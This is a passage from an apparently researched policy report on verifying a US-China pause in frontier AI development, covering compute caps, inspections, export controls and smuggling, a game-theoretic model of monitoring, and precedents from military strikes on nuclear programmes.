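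The draft allows undeclared clusters of up to 16 H100s. An owner of 16 could pass the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP undetected in one to three weeks, but would need years to reach the ceiling. The limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of existing models is weaker, because 16 chips could reach it in about ten weeks to six months.

### What would inspectors do?

Each member would have 120 days to gather its larger clusters into declared sites and submit a register of the chips, with serial numbers where possible. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Companies could keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are. Owners of small clusters might have to move them into a bigger building and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

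Governments would search their own territory using sales records, mandatory reports and interviews with the technicians who install cooling and power equipment. Other members would check that search, and might inspect sites such as aluminium smelters, which use as much electricity as a large data centre and could conceal one.

A developer planning a run between the two thresholds would hand over the code, give inspectors supervised access to the data, and estimate the FLOP required. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only methods on an approved list. At other times, inspectors would make sure the chips were running only existing models. They could use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and repeat a sample of the declared work to see whether the results matched. If they could not be sure what some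 chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

Scher and colleagues compare this to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and over 23,000 seals at nuclear sites. The comparison gives some reason to hope that inspectors could get access, but checking AI chips is harder in one respect, because a chip can switch from permitted to forbidden work without being moved. A seal that shows nobody has moved a container of uranium would not detect that kind of change.

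### Can hardware do the checking?

Permanent inspectors in every large data centre would be expensive and would worry companies with secrets to protect. Several research groups therefore want to build some of the checks into the equipment. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes putting a second, tamper-resistant processor beside each AI chip to verify what the chip is doing. If two blocs did not trust each other's processors, each could supply its own, and the device would lock unless both processors agreed.

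Aarne and Petrie would also have inspectors test one finished device in every thousand. If someone had slipped 1,000 doctored devices into production, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%. A cheat who needed only a handful would probably get through, so Aarne and Petrie would combine the tests with cameras, background checks on factory staff and random allocation of devices to customers.

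None of this hardware is ready. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress and expected a secure system to take another two to five years. A 2026 working paper from MIRI, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, describes equipment that would fit existing data centres and keep confidential data inside them, but it exists only as a design.

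The more optimistic *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that governments could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, even under pessimistic assumptions. Money should not be the obstacle, as Kokotajlo estimates that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and that verification would add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. Until the equipment exists, a treaty would have to rely on people inside the data centres or on switching chips off.

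### Better algorithms

A fixed cap on training compute gets weaker every year because better algorithms need less computation to reach the same capability. The MIRI draft uses a figure from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues, in which the FLOP needed falls to a third each year. At that rate, training would need only 1/27 as much computation after three years.

A model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would then take only 3.7 × 10^22. A developer would need 37 chips for a month instead of 1,000. Sixteen chips, which nobody would have to declare, could train the model in 67 days, or in 27 days at MIRI's faster rate. After a little over four years, the training run would take less than 10^22 FLOP and would no longer be monitored at all.

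This measurement may understate the problem because it predates the speed-up in AI research that Amodei reported in 2026. Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own, equivalent to nearly two years of average progress.

Governments could respond by repeatedly lowering the cap. Miotti proposed a review at least once a year for this purpose, and the MIRI draft would let the head of its technical body change the limits immediately in an emergency, for up to 30 days without approval. But each reduction means searching for smaller clusters, which are harder to find. If the trend continued for long enough, home computers would become dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to try. They conclude that a cap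 on compute can last only if governments also restrict research.

### Can anyone police research?

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments might check compliance with such limits. One difficulty is that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 came from work that used fewer than eight H100 chips. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

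Inspectors have other advantages. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need more chips to test them. Only a few thousand to tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier, and most would probably obey the law. Scher guesses that a criminal ban would cut effort on such research to 1–10% of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, those three years of improvement would take thirty even at the 10% level. Both the guess and the assumption of proportional slowing are speculative, and the assumption probably overstates the delay, because the easiest discoveries might still come quickly.

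The paper lists 28 ways to check compliance. Governments could immediately use some of them, such as interviews, ordinary intelligence work and rewards for whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Other methods are less proven. For example, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand an inspection of any site at short notice, but none has ever done so.

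One of the most useful proposals is to check the code of training runs at monitored sites for unfamiliar methods. A secret group might discover a better algorithm on a few hidden chips, but it would want a large cluster to make full use of it, and inspectors there would see the new method. AI could do most of the review and protect trade secrets by reporting only suspected violations. This would require a system that both sides trusted and that a developer could not fool, and neither side has one yet.

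Limits on computing power become harder to enforce as AI takes over AI research. A secret project now needs scientists, who may reveal it. Once AI can do their work, the project needs only chips and a copy of a capable model. Scher considers undeclared data centres the hardest problem. Scher also warns that a government could use tools for monitoring researchers against its political opponents.

### Compute spent after training

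A limit on training does not cover inference, which developers can use to make up for a smaller training run. Scher and colleagues left inference largely unrestricted because, in August 2025, existing models did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. That judgement is harder to defend now that AI has begun to accelerate its own development.

Inspectors would therefore need to know what the models were working on as well as whether anyone was training them. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that aggregate figures, such as training FLOP or the share of compute used for training, give too little information to expose a covert project.

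Scher discusses two remedies. Filters could scan requests and answers for signs of forbidden research, much as AI companies already screen for other misuse, or chips could accept only approved models. Companies could easily add a category to their filters, but it would be much harder to prove to a foreign inspector that the filters covered every chip and that users were not disguising their work. The closest precedent for restricting chips to approved models is copy protection on films and music, which has a poor record.

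### Training across several sites

A developer might also split a training run between buildings that each look too small to matter. Scher and Thiergart feared that clusters of perhaps 5,000 chips could work together like this, so they recommended tracking the chips themselves rather than relying on finding secret data centres.

They also suggested limiting how much data can leave each group of chips. During training, the groups have to exchange updates to the model's weights. For a model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, a full update is a terabyte. Under a limit of 10 megabytes a second, sending it would take about 28 hours. The text of a conversation is tiny by comparison, so customers would hardly notice the limit.

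Scher and Thiergart thought this would need only minor changes to existing technology, along with physical access to the site. It is probably the most practical technical check, but it gets weaker as researchers find ways to train with less communication. The MIRI draft would ban research on such methods for that reason. It would also count separate groups of chips as a single cluster if they had a fast enough connection or worked on the same task.

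### What have US export controls achieved?

The United States has tried to limit China's access to AI chips since 2022. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires exporters to obtain a licence. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), this requirement has covered Chinese companies' subsidiaries anywhere in the world since November 2023.

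The United States loosened some of these controls in January 2026. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption that BIS would refuse to license sales to China of the Nvidia H200, a more powerful successor to the H100, with case-by-case review. One condition caps computing power. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* reports that exporters must show that the total computing power they send will not exceed 50% of what they ship to US customers.

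Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries without importing them. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, wherever the data centres are. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says the rule also requires licences for most chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass the chips on. The rule is too recent to have shown results.

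Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in the country. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 of that middle figure, and the rest is an allowance for undetected smuggling. Customs records offer separate evidence. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

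China is also making more of its own chips. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Huawei reportedly produced 200,000 Ascend 910B chips in 2024, when Nvidia legally delivered about a million processors to China. More recently, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* reported that Chinese manufacturers had delivered 1.65 million AI chips. Those chips are less capable, and the article puts Chinese makers five to ten years behind Nvidia and its American rival AMD. But inspectors who relied on TSMC's records would miss any chips China made itself.

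Export controls have probably kept China's stock of compute much smaller than it would otherwise be. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that with no exports or smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much newly made AI compute as China in 2026. With unrestricted H200 sales to China, that ratio would fall to between 1.2 and 6.7.

It is much less clear that the controls have slowed Chinese laboratories. The AI Futures Project puts them only four to eight months behind, a small gap for companies with so little compute. Copying American models and methods probably helps explain why the gap is small. We cannot tell from figures on chip supply whether, without the controls, Chinese laboratories would have drawn level with American ones or would be about where they are now.

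The controls are a discouraging precedent for a worldwide cap. A thousand chips could reach the ceiling in a month, and Epoch AI's middle estimate of the smuggled stock is 660,000. Outside estimates of China's total are also far too rough to show whether a thousand chips are missing. Epoch AI's figures imply about 2 million H100-equivalents, while ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* arrived at 2.8 million by estimating what Chinese companies need.

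But export controls are harder to enforce than a treaty between willing governments would be, because China has never agreed to them and American officials cannot search its data centres. Under the MIRI draft, China would have promised to find the smuggled chips itself and to let inspectors check the results. If a state refused to join, the coalition would again have to rely on export controls and estimates made from outside the country.

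## What would make rival states keep an agreement?

No court can make the United States or China pay damages for breaking an agreement, as it could a company that broke a contract. An agreement between them therefore lasts only as long as both governments prefer keeping it to breaking it. Economists call such an agreement *self-enforcing*.

A self-enforcing agreement has to leave both sides better off than they would be without it. Each side must be able to detect a breach in time to respond. The injured side must also want to carry out its response after a breach, because a rival will ignore a threat that would mainly hurt the country making it. Cold War negotiators knew this. According to Gan, a 1989 US government assessment of START, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, treated collecting information as separate from judging whether a breach mattered and having countermeasures ready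 in time.

The economist Scott Barrett argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that environmental treaties work when their terms give countries a reason to join and comply. The usual example is the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It barred members from trading in those chemicals with non-member countries, so outsiders lost more of their market each time a country joined. Members also had good reason to apply the ban, because it stopped factories from moving abroad.

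An embargo on AI chips for countries that refuse a pause would work in a similar way, but an AI agreement needs much faster detection. A country that secretly made banned refrigerants gained only a little money and did a little damage, while one that secretly built much more capable AI might gain a lead that nobody could reverse.

### Inspection can be a threat

Faster detection requires more access, which governments have reasons to refuse. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman asked in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) why states seldom limit their weapons when doing so could save both sides money. They concluded that the access inspectors need to confirm that a state is complying can also show an enemy where and how to attack. If no level of access is both sufficient and safe, the states keep arming, even if each would have kept its promise.

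Some kinds of AI inspection are more dangerous to the inspected state than others. A register of data centres could help a rival choose targets, but satellites can already see the largest sites, so declaring those reveals little. Inspectors inside a data centre are a greater risk, because they might learn how to copy the models or discover which chips are used for military work. A government could keep its military data centres closed to inspectors, but its rival would then suspect that forbidden training was taking place there. Equipment that checks a chip's computations without revealing them would ease this problem, but so far it exists only as designs.

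Wagman does not expect the United States and China to ever trust each other on AI, but argues that a pact does not require trust. Checks that work even if the other side lies can give each government the confidence it needs. The Cold War supports this argument, since the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missiles while still aiming them at each other. But governments that distrust each other need more inspection to feel confident, and are also more afraid of what the inspectors will learn.

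### How much monitoring is enough?

Gan examines these conditions in a game between a leader and a follower, with the same prisoner's dilemma payoffs as before. Each gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If only one advances, it gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. The two first agree on how much monitoring to buy, and each pays its share. If one then advances in secret and its rival finds out in time, the rival restarts its own programme and both get 1.0.

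With these numbers, the threat to restart is credible, because the injured country gets 1.0 by restarting and only 0.6 by waiting. Restarting wins back half the control over the future, which is worth 1.2 after allowing for the chance of catastrophe. Development spending and added danger take away 0.8, leaving a net gain of 0.4 over waiting.

Suppose a country that cheats has a probability p of being caught in time. Its expected payoff is

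p × 1.0 + (1 − p) × 3.2

Cheating has the same expected value as complying, 2.5, when the chance of detection, p, is about 32%. Monitoring can therefore deter a breakout even if it would miss two out of three, because a state caught cheating loses so much.

The chance of catching a breakout depends on how often monitoring produces a finding and on how long the other country has to respond. If m is the average number of findings a month while a country is cheating, and w is the response window in months, then

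p = 1 − e^(−mw)

For p to reach 32%, the monthly rate of discovery, m, must be at least 0.383/w, where w is the number of months the follower would need to catch up with the leader. At the start of the pause w is 12, so m must be at least 0.032. At that rate, inspectors would take 31 months on average to discover a secret programme.

Gan assumes that monitoring at intensity m costs each country 27m. Neither would pay more than the 1.5 it gains by pausing instead of racing, so the most monitoring they would buy is 1.5/27, or 0.056 findings a month. The shortest window in which that amount still deters cheating is

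0.383 / 0.0556 = 6.89 months

Gan calls this minimum response time the *critical window*. If a country has less time to respond, the burden of deterring its rival outweighs the benefit of the agreement.

This is a weak kind of safety, because with just enough monitoring to deter a breakout, a government that tried one anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Even if both countries bought as much monitoring as they were willing to pay for, the chance of success at the start of the pause would still be 51%. The agreement therefore depends on both governments correctly judging that cheating is not worth the risk. People who think a single breakout could end in human extinction would want a much lower chance of success. Cutting it to 10% would take 0.19 findings a month and cost each country 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the pause.

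The figure of 27 is not based on evidence, and it covers only the resources used for monitoring. It leaves out the loss of secrets, the problem Coe and Vaynman describe. If that loss raised the total from 27 to more than 47, an increase of about three quarters, the two countries could not agree on a pause.

### Why the agreement runs out of time

During the pause neither country improves its AI, so the gap between them stays the same. But in the model both keep installing chips, and their computing power doubles every six months. A follower that breaks out later has more chips and catches up sooner. The leader then has less time to respond, and both countries must pay for more monitoring.

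| Months into the pause | Response window in months | Findings a month needed to deter a breakout | Each country's payoff after paying for them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.044 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

In Gan's model, a country gets a payoff of 1.0 from racing. The agreement is still barely worth keeping in month 18, but not in month 24. At month 18.9 the window shrinks to 6.89 months, and from then on at least one country would rather race than keep the agreement.

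A treaty with a fixed inspection standard could fail without anyone noticing. At the start of a pause, a rule requiring inspectors to find any secret programme within a year is only just adequate. A year into the pause, the follower would need only 8.6 months to catch up, so inspectors who took ten months to find a secret programme would meet the standard but be too late.

Month 18.9 is not a forecast, because it depends on assumed values for everything from the monitoring cost to the worth of controlling the future. The model is more useful for showing which changes matter most:

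| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| The injured country needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The injured country needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The countries start level, and a lead of 12 months' progress is decisive | 12.4 |
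| The countries start level, and a lead of six months' progress is decisive | Never holds |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |

Halving the cost of monitoring helps most. The agreement then holds until month 31.8 of a planned 36-month pause, after which too little time remains for a breakout to succeed before the pause ends.

Joint safety research helps because it makes the pause more valuable. In the example, it lowers the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 6.8% while both countries comply. Each country's payoff from the pause rises from 2.5 to 2.6, so each is less tempted to cheat and will pay more for monitoring. The critical window falls to 5.44 months.

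A simpler remedy, missing from the table, is for both countries to stop adding chips. The clock runs only because research capacity keeps growing, so in this model it would then stop. MIRI's draft treaty would allow a limit on the world's yearly chip production, which would help stop the clock as well as prevent stockpiling. Companies would strongly resist such a limit because they would lose chips they need to serve customers as well as those they might use for forbidden training.

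Whether an agreement lasts also depends on how much governments fear AI, and more fear does not always help. If they thought a race carried only a 28% risk of catastrophe, they would gain so little from a pause that the agreement would fail almost at once. If they thought the risk was 80%, they would badly want the pause, but a country could cheat and count on the other being reluctant to restart the race. With the other payoffs unchanged, the threat to restart stops being credible once governments believe the risk of catastrophe from a race exceeds about 53%. In Gan's 80% case, safety research makes a race less dangerous, so the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months, but the agreement then holds only until month 10.4.

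The model makes agreements seem easier to keep by treating every finding as true and public, whereas real inspectors would raise false alarms. Even when an agreement is possible, two governments that each expect the other to race will still race. On the other hand, the game covers only one round of decisions, and countries that expect to renew an agreement many times have more to lose by breaking it.

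### Plan A

Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, is the most detailed scenario for a pause of this kind. It is a recommendation rather than a forecast. In it, the United States and China act together, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

The two governments agree in 2029 not to race. They let AI improve under joint rules until 2035, when it reaches the level of top human experts, and then pause for five years. Each government declares its computing power. Inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and developers may train models only in audited clusters. Researchers must also make their ideas public.

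To limit the damage if the agreement breaks down, the plan provides for chips that can be disabled remotely and for data centres in third countries. A government that walked out would then lose some of the computing power it had built up during the truce. In terms of the game, this slows a breakout and gives the other side longer to respond.

A five-year pause is more than three times as long as the 18.9 months in Gan's main example. The gap may be even wider, because two countries that had shared their research for six years could be nearly level by 2035. A breakout between equals succeeds by opening a decisive lead, and if that lead is 12 months' progress at full speed, the agreement fails after 12.4 months. If compute kept doubling every six months, each country would have about 1,000 times as much by the end of the pause. A secret programme could then gain in 16 days the lead that would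 have taken a year at the start.

But these figures assume that the cheat uses a whole country's research compute, and Plan A's audits are meant to prevent exactly that. Suppose instead that a secret programme has only a share s of the compute. Research speed in the model rises with the square root of compute, so the window after d months becomes

w = (12 / ln 2) × ln(1 + 2^(−d/12) / √s)

Kokotajlo estimates that about 99% of AI compute sits in large data centres, which would leave about 1% for a secret programme. With s at 1%, research runs at a tenth of full speed, and the window stays above 6.89 months until about month 52, when less than eight months of the pause remain. On these assumptions, a five-year pause is hopeless without good audits but looks nearly feasible with them.

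This calculation is rough because Gan's game starts with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering, while Plan A pauses at a higher level, where AI would speed up research more. The calculation also leaves out better algorithms. If a secret group found a method that made its chips ten times as productive, the agreement would fail around month 32 instead of month 52.

When the AI Futures Project announced Plan A, the main dispute was about algorithms. One reader argued that if researchers keep publishing freely, they will probably discover a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. The reader wanted governments to restrict publication, as the United States has done with military radar. Kokotajlo replied that such restrictions would make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous AI is. Plan A includes measures to slow progress in algorithms but doesn't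 ban sharing ideas.

Another reader pointed out that if American and Chinese officials sat in each other's laboratories and kept the results secret from everyone else, both governments would still learn of any very efficient method. Either could then run it on hidden chips. The agreement would last only if both governments feared the technology enough to refuse to use it, even while suspecting that their rival was using it. Neither openness nor secrecy solves this problem, which is a strong reason to slow the research itself.

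One contributor to the plan prefers a version that tightly limits the supply of chips but lets algorithms improve, and thinks this alone could provide a delay of 15 to 30 years. Fewer chips would slow Gan's clock, but better algorithms would speed it up again. The Project also sketches a stricter alternative, Plan S, which aims for a delay of more than 25 years, and concedes that Plan S might be better than Plan A.

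### Could trade threats bring China in?

A pause preserves countries' ranking in AI as well as their level of technology. Simon Goldstein and Salib expect China to reject permanent second place, so they want the United States to be ready to threaten trade restrictions that would last until China agrees to a mutual slowdown.

Gan's game suggests that they are right about China's reluctance. If the follower expects to get 45% of control over the future instead of 50%, it gains less from pausing and more from a successful breakout, and the agreement fails at month 10.8. If it expects 40%, the agreement lasts less than three months.

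A trade threat would work by making a race less attractive to China. If it lowered China's payoff for racing from 1.0 to 0.7, with everything else in the main example unchanged, the critical window would fall to about 5.9 months and the agreement would last until about month 23 instead of month 18.9. The United States could get a similar result by offering China a larger share of control. If China expected 55%, the agreement would last until month 25.7. American politicians might find that harder to defend than tariffs, but the United States would not need to damage its own economy.

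The threat has to be believable, but there are several reasons to doubt it. China controls roughly 70% of the world's supply of rare earths, minerals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. It has already restricted exports of them in response to American pressure, according to China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds*. The same article reports that Intel, Qualcomm and other American chipmakers have earned more in China than at home, and that suppliers found ways around earlier tariffs. Under the 2025 trade truce, China suspended licensing rules that covered magnets and related know-how as well as the minerals. One speaker at the Council on Foreign Relations' *Media Briefing Making Sense of the Trump Xi Summit* called those rules "very extreme".

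A complete break with China would be expensive for Americans too. *How To Manage Tech Competition with China* (McFaul, 2026) puts the cost to the US economy at more than $1 trillion in lost sales over a decade. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the United States did not want to decouple from China, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Saying this publicly makes it harder for the US government to convince Beijing that it would cut off most trade.

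The United States has already used much of its most obvious leverage, which is China's access to chips. Bessent said that China had ordered few of the H200 chips it was allowed to buy, because it was trying to build its own industry. The United States had also just restricted Chinese companies' access to chips in foreign data centres, without offering to lift the restriction in return for a pause. A threat can encourage a deal only if the other side expects the pressure to stop once it agrees. If China expects American controls to continue whatever it does, the controls give it a reason to make more chips rather than to slow down.

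### What have Trump and Xi agreed?

Before Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, Campbell (2026) judged in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* that a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely, but that the two leaders might cooperate on AI's worst risks. The result was close to what Campbell expected. The two governments set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, to meet again in November, and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

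Trump and Xi did not agree to limit anything at their summit. In *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, García Herrero (2026) concluded that neither government intended to slow down. In *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*, Prescott (2026) wrote that people might remember the summit as "a fatal blunder". The two governments also used different names for the technology. The White House announced that the leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, but the Chinese government's statement the next day still called it AI.

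An incident channel could still be useful in a later agreement. If inspectors found an undeclared building that used as much power as a data centre, their government could ask for an explanation before restarting its own programme, so a false alarm would be less likely to end the pause. But a state that was cheating could use the discussion to gain time. In Gan's example, a one-month delay in responding shortens the agreement by about four months.

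The dialogue seems to have begun. On 11 November the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported Bessent's statement that the two countries had launched it (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). The talks have apparently produced no published result.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they had agreed to set minimum safety rules for AI. But Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

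The leaders' most specific commitment, as Bessent described it, was that no major military operation should start without a human being involved. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how this will work. Compliance would be very hard to verify, because an outside observer of a missile launch cannot tell whether a person or a program made the decision. Both sides may still keep the promise, since neither leader has much to gain by handing such decisions to a machine, but it gives inspectors no practice in checking compliance.

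Trump and Xi plan to hold their fourth meeting of the year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. AsiaOne expects them to address tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce, which now runs until January.

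## What has force achieved against weapons programmes?

If a state outside an AI agreement keeps building despite sanctions, some advocates of such agreements would support attacking its data centres. The closest evidence on how such attacks might turn out comes from attempts to stop countries from acquiring nuclear weapons.

A nuclear bomb needs either plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Plutonium forms in a reactor, and chemists extract it from the used fuel. To enrich uranium, engineers usually spin it as a gas in thousands of centrifuges, which separate out uranium-235, the rare form used in bombs. The difference matters to an attacker because a reactor is one large building, while a country can spread its centrifuges over several sites and bury them.

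| Case | Target and means | Effect on the programme | What the state did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osirak, 1981 | Israeli aircraft bombed a reactor near Baghdad | Lost the reactor; experts disagree about whether this delayed a bomb | Iraq began a larger, secret programme |
| Iraq, 1991–2003 | Bombing, then UN inspectors backed by sanctions and further strikes | Ended | Iraq obstructed the inspectors but did not rebuild |
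| Syria, 2007 | Israeli aircraft bombed an unfinished reactor | Ended, as far as anyone knows | Syria bulldozed the site and did not retaliate |
| Stuxnet, about 2009–2010 | A computer worm damaged Iranian centrifuges | Delay of months | Iran replaced the machines and kept enriching |
| Iran, June 2025 | Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites for 12 days | Lost most known enrichment capacity; length of delay unknown | Iran kept inspectors out of the bombed sites |
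| Iran, 2026 | Further strikes in a war that began on 28 February | Slowed, but not stopped | Iran still refused access in November |

### Did the Osirak raid delay an Iraqi bomb?

In 1975 France agreed to sell Iraq a research reactor, later called Osirak. Israel tried to stop the project through diplomacy, then sabotage. In April 1979 its agents bombed the reactor core as it awaited shipment in a French port, but only damaged it. On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the reactor in less than two minutes, before it started operating. According to Fields, in *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981*, the raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian.

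Whether this delayed an Iraqi bomb depends on how much plutonium the reactor could have produced. The political scientist Dan Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* collects estimates of its yearly output if Iraq had evaded all inspections. The CIA estimated about 1 kilogram, the Iraqis 2, the French 4 and the Israelis 8. Even the most sophisticated bomb needs about 5 kilograms, so these estimates imply that producing enough plutonium for one bomb would have taken between eight months and five years.

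Iraq would also have had to deceive the French technicians who worked at the site every day. Reiter reports that diverting enough plutonium for one bomb would have taken about 1,200 movements of highly radioactive rods. France would probably have noticed and cut off the fuel.

The raid freed Saddam Hussein from this supervision. In September 1981 he brought Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, back from detention to work on a secret weapons programme. Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could confirm the reactor was gone. According to Reiter, the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. The Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* gives a smaller, tenfold increase.

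*Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) reports, from new Iraqi sources, that the attack on Osirak triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before, although it also forced Iraq to take a slower, harder technical route. The programme was very inefficient, but a decade later Iraq was close to being able to make nuclear weapons.

Defenders of the raid point out that Iraq still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Jeremy Tamsett, whose defence Reiter considers the best, argues that losing Osirak forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to enrichment, which it could not master in time. Amos Yadlin, a retired Israeli general who flew in the raid, argues more broadly in INSS's *The Begin Doctrine* that even a short delay is valuable. Engineers may expect a determined state to rebuild in a few years, but wars and other crises can divert its attention and money for much longer.

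Reiter answers that Iraq would have had no bomb by 1991 even without the raid, because its scientists had not solved other problems, such as how to compress the bomb's core with explosives. By August 1990 they had one working centrifuge and planned to build 1,000, which Jafar expected to be ready by 1993 or 1994.

The raid's effect depends on whether Saddam would have started a secret programme anyway. He had told aides before the raid that Iraq needed nuclear weapons, according to Bennett Ramberg, a former State Department official, in the Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy*, so he might well have tried later. But before 1981 the effort was drifting and badly organised, and the raid brought it money and a purpose. The raid probably gained Israel little time. Saddam's decision to invade Kuwait did far more to keep Iraq from getting the bomb, and Israel could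 not have counted on that.

### Inspectors with an army behind them

During the 1991 Gulf War, the United States bombed Iraq's nuclear sites but missed much of the programme because it did not know some of the facilities existed. UN inspectors then found and dismantled the rest. The ceasefire terms required Iraq to accept the inspectors, and an embargo on its oil gave it a reason to cooperate.

Iraq often obstructed the inspectors, and in January 1993 the United States used force again, firing cruise missiles at an enrichment plant that had largely survived the war. Fuhrmann judges in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that the strike significantly curtailed one of Iraq's enrichment methods. A larger American and British campaign in December 1998 appears to have hit only one site that mattered to the nuclear programme.

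Ramberg concludes that bombing slowed Iraq's weapons programme but that only inspectors with the authority to destroy equipment removed the danger. Iraq's disarmament was the most complete success against an advanced programme, but it took a major war and then years of sanctions that did great harm to ordinary Iraqis.

It also failed to convince the governments that had demanded it. The inspectors left in 1998, and the United States invaded in 2003 partly because it believed Iraq had restarted its weapons programmes. American investigators later found that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991.

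### Syria and Stuxnet

Syria was secretly building a reactor at al-Kibar with North Korean help. In 2007 Israel's prime minister asked President George W. Bush to destroy it. Bush thought the mission would be easy but refused, because he feared "severe blowback" from attacking a sovereign country without warning. Israel bombed the site itself that September.

Syria could have retaliated, since it had missiles, chemical weapons and a border with Israel. Yadlin thinks it didn't because Israel stayed silent about the raid, which let President Bashar al-Assad avoid public humiliation. Few governments condemned the attack.

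Syria never rebuilt the reactor. Ramberg argues this was because it lacked the scientific capacity to do so without foreign help. The civil war that began in 2011 then made another attempt very unlikely, so nobody can tell how long the delay would have lasted in peacetime.

Iran was much harder to stop because it could make its own centrifuges. Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, infected the equipment that controlled the centrifuges at Natanz. It changed their speed while showing the operators normal readings, probably destroying about 1,000 of them. But Ramberg estimates that cyberattacks on Iran's centrifuges delayed the programme by only months. Stuxnet was still much cheaper than an air campaign and did not start a war.

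### What is left of Iran's programme?

For a time, sanctions and negotiation achieved more than Stuxnet. In 2015 Iran agreed to strict limits on enrichment in return for sanctions relief. The IAEA's inspectors reported that Iran was complying when President Trump withdrew from the agreement in 2018. Iran later began enriching uranium to 60% uranium-235, close to the roughly 90% that weapons designers prefer.

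On 13 June 2025 Israel began a 12-day bombing campaign, which the United States joined. The two countries destroyed or badly damaged all but one of Iran's declared enrichment plants. The exception may be a plant at Isfahan, which Iran had declared the day before the bombing began and the IAEA had planned to inspect the day it began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported in November that inspectors still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material.

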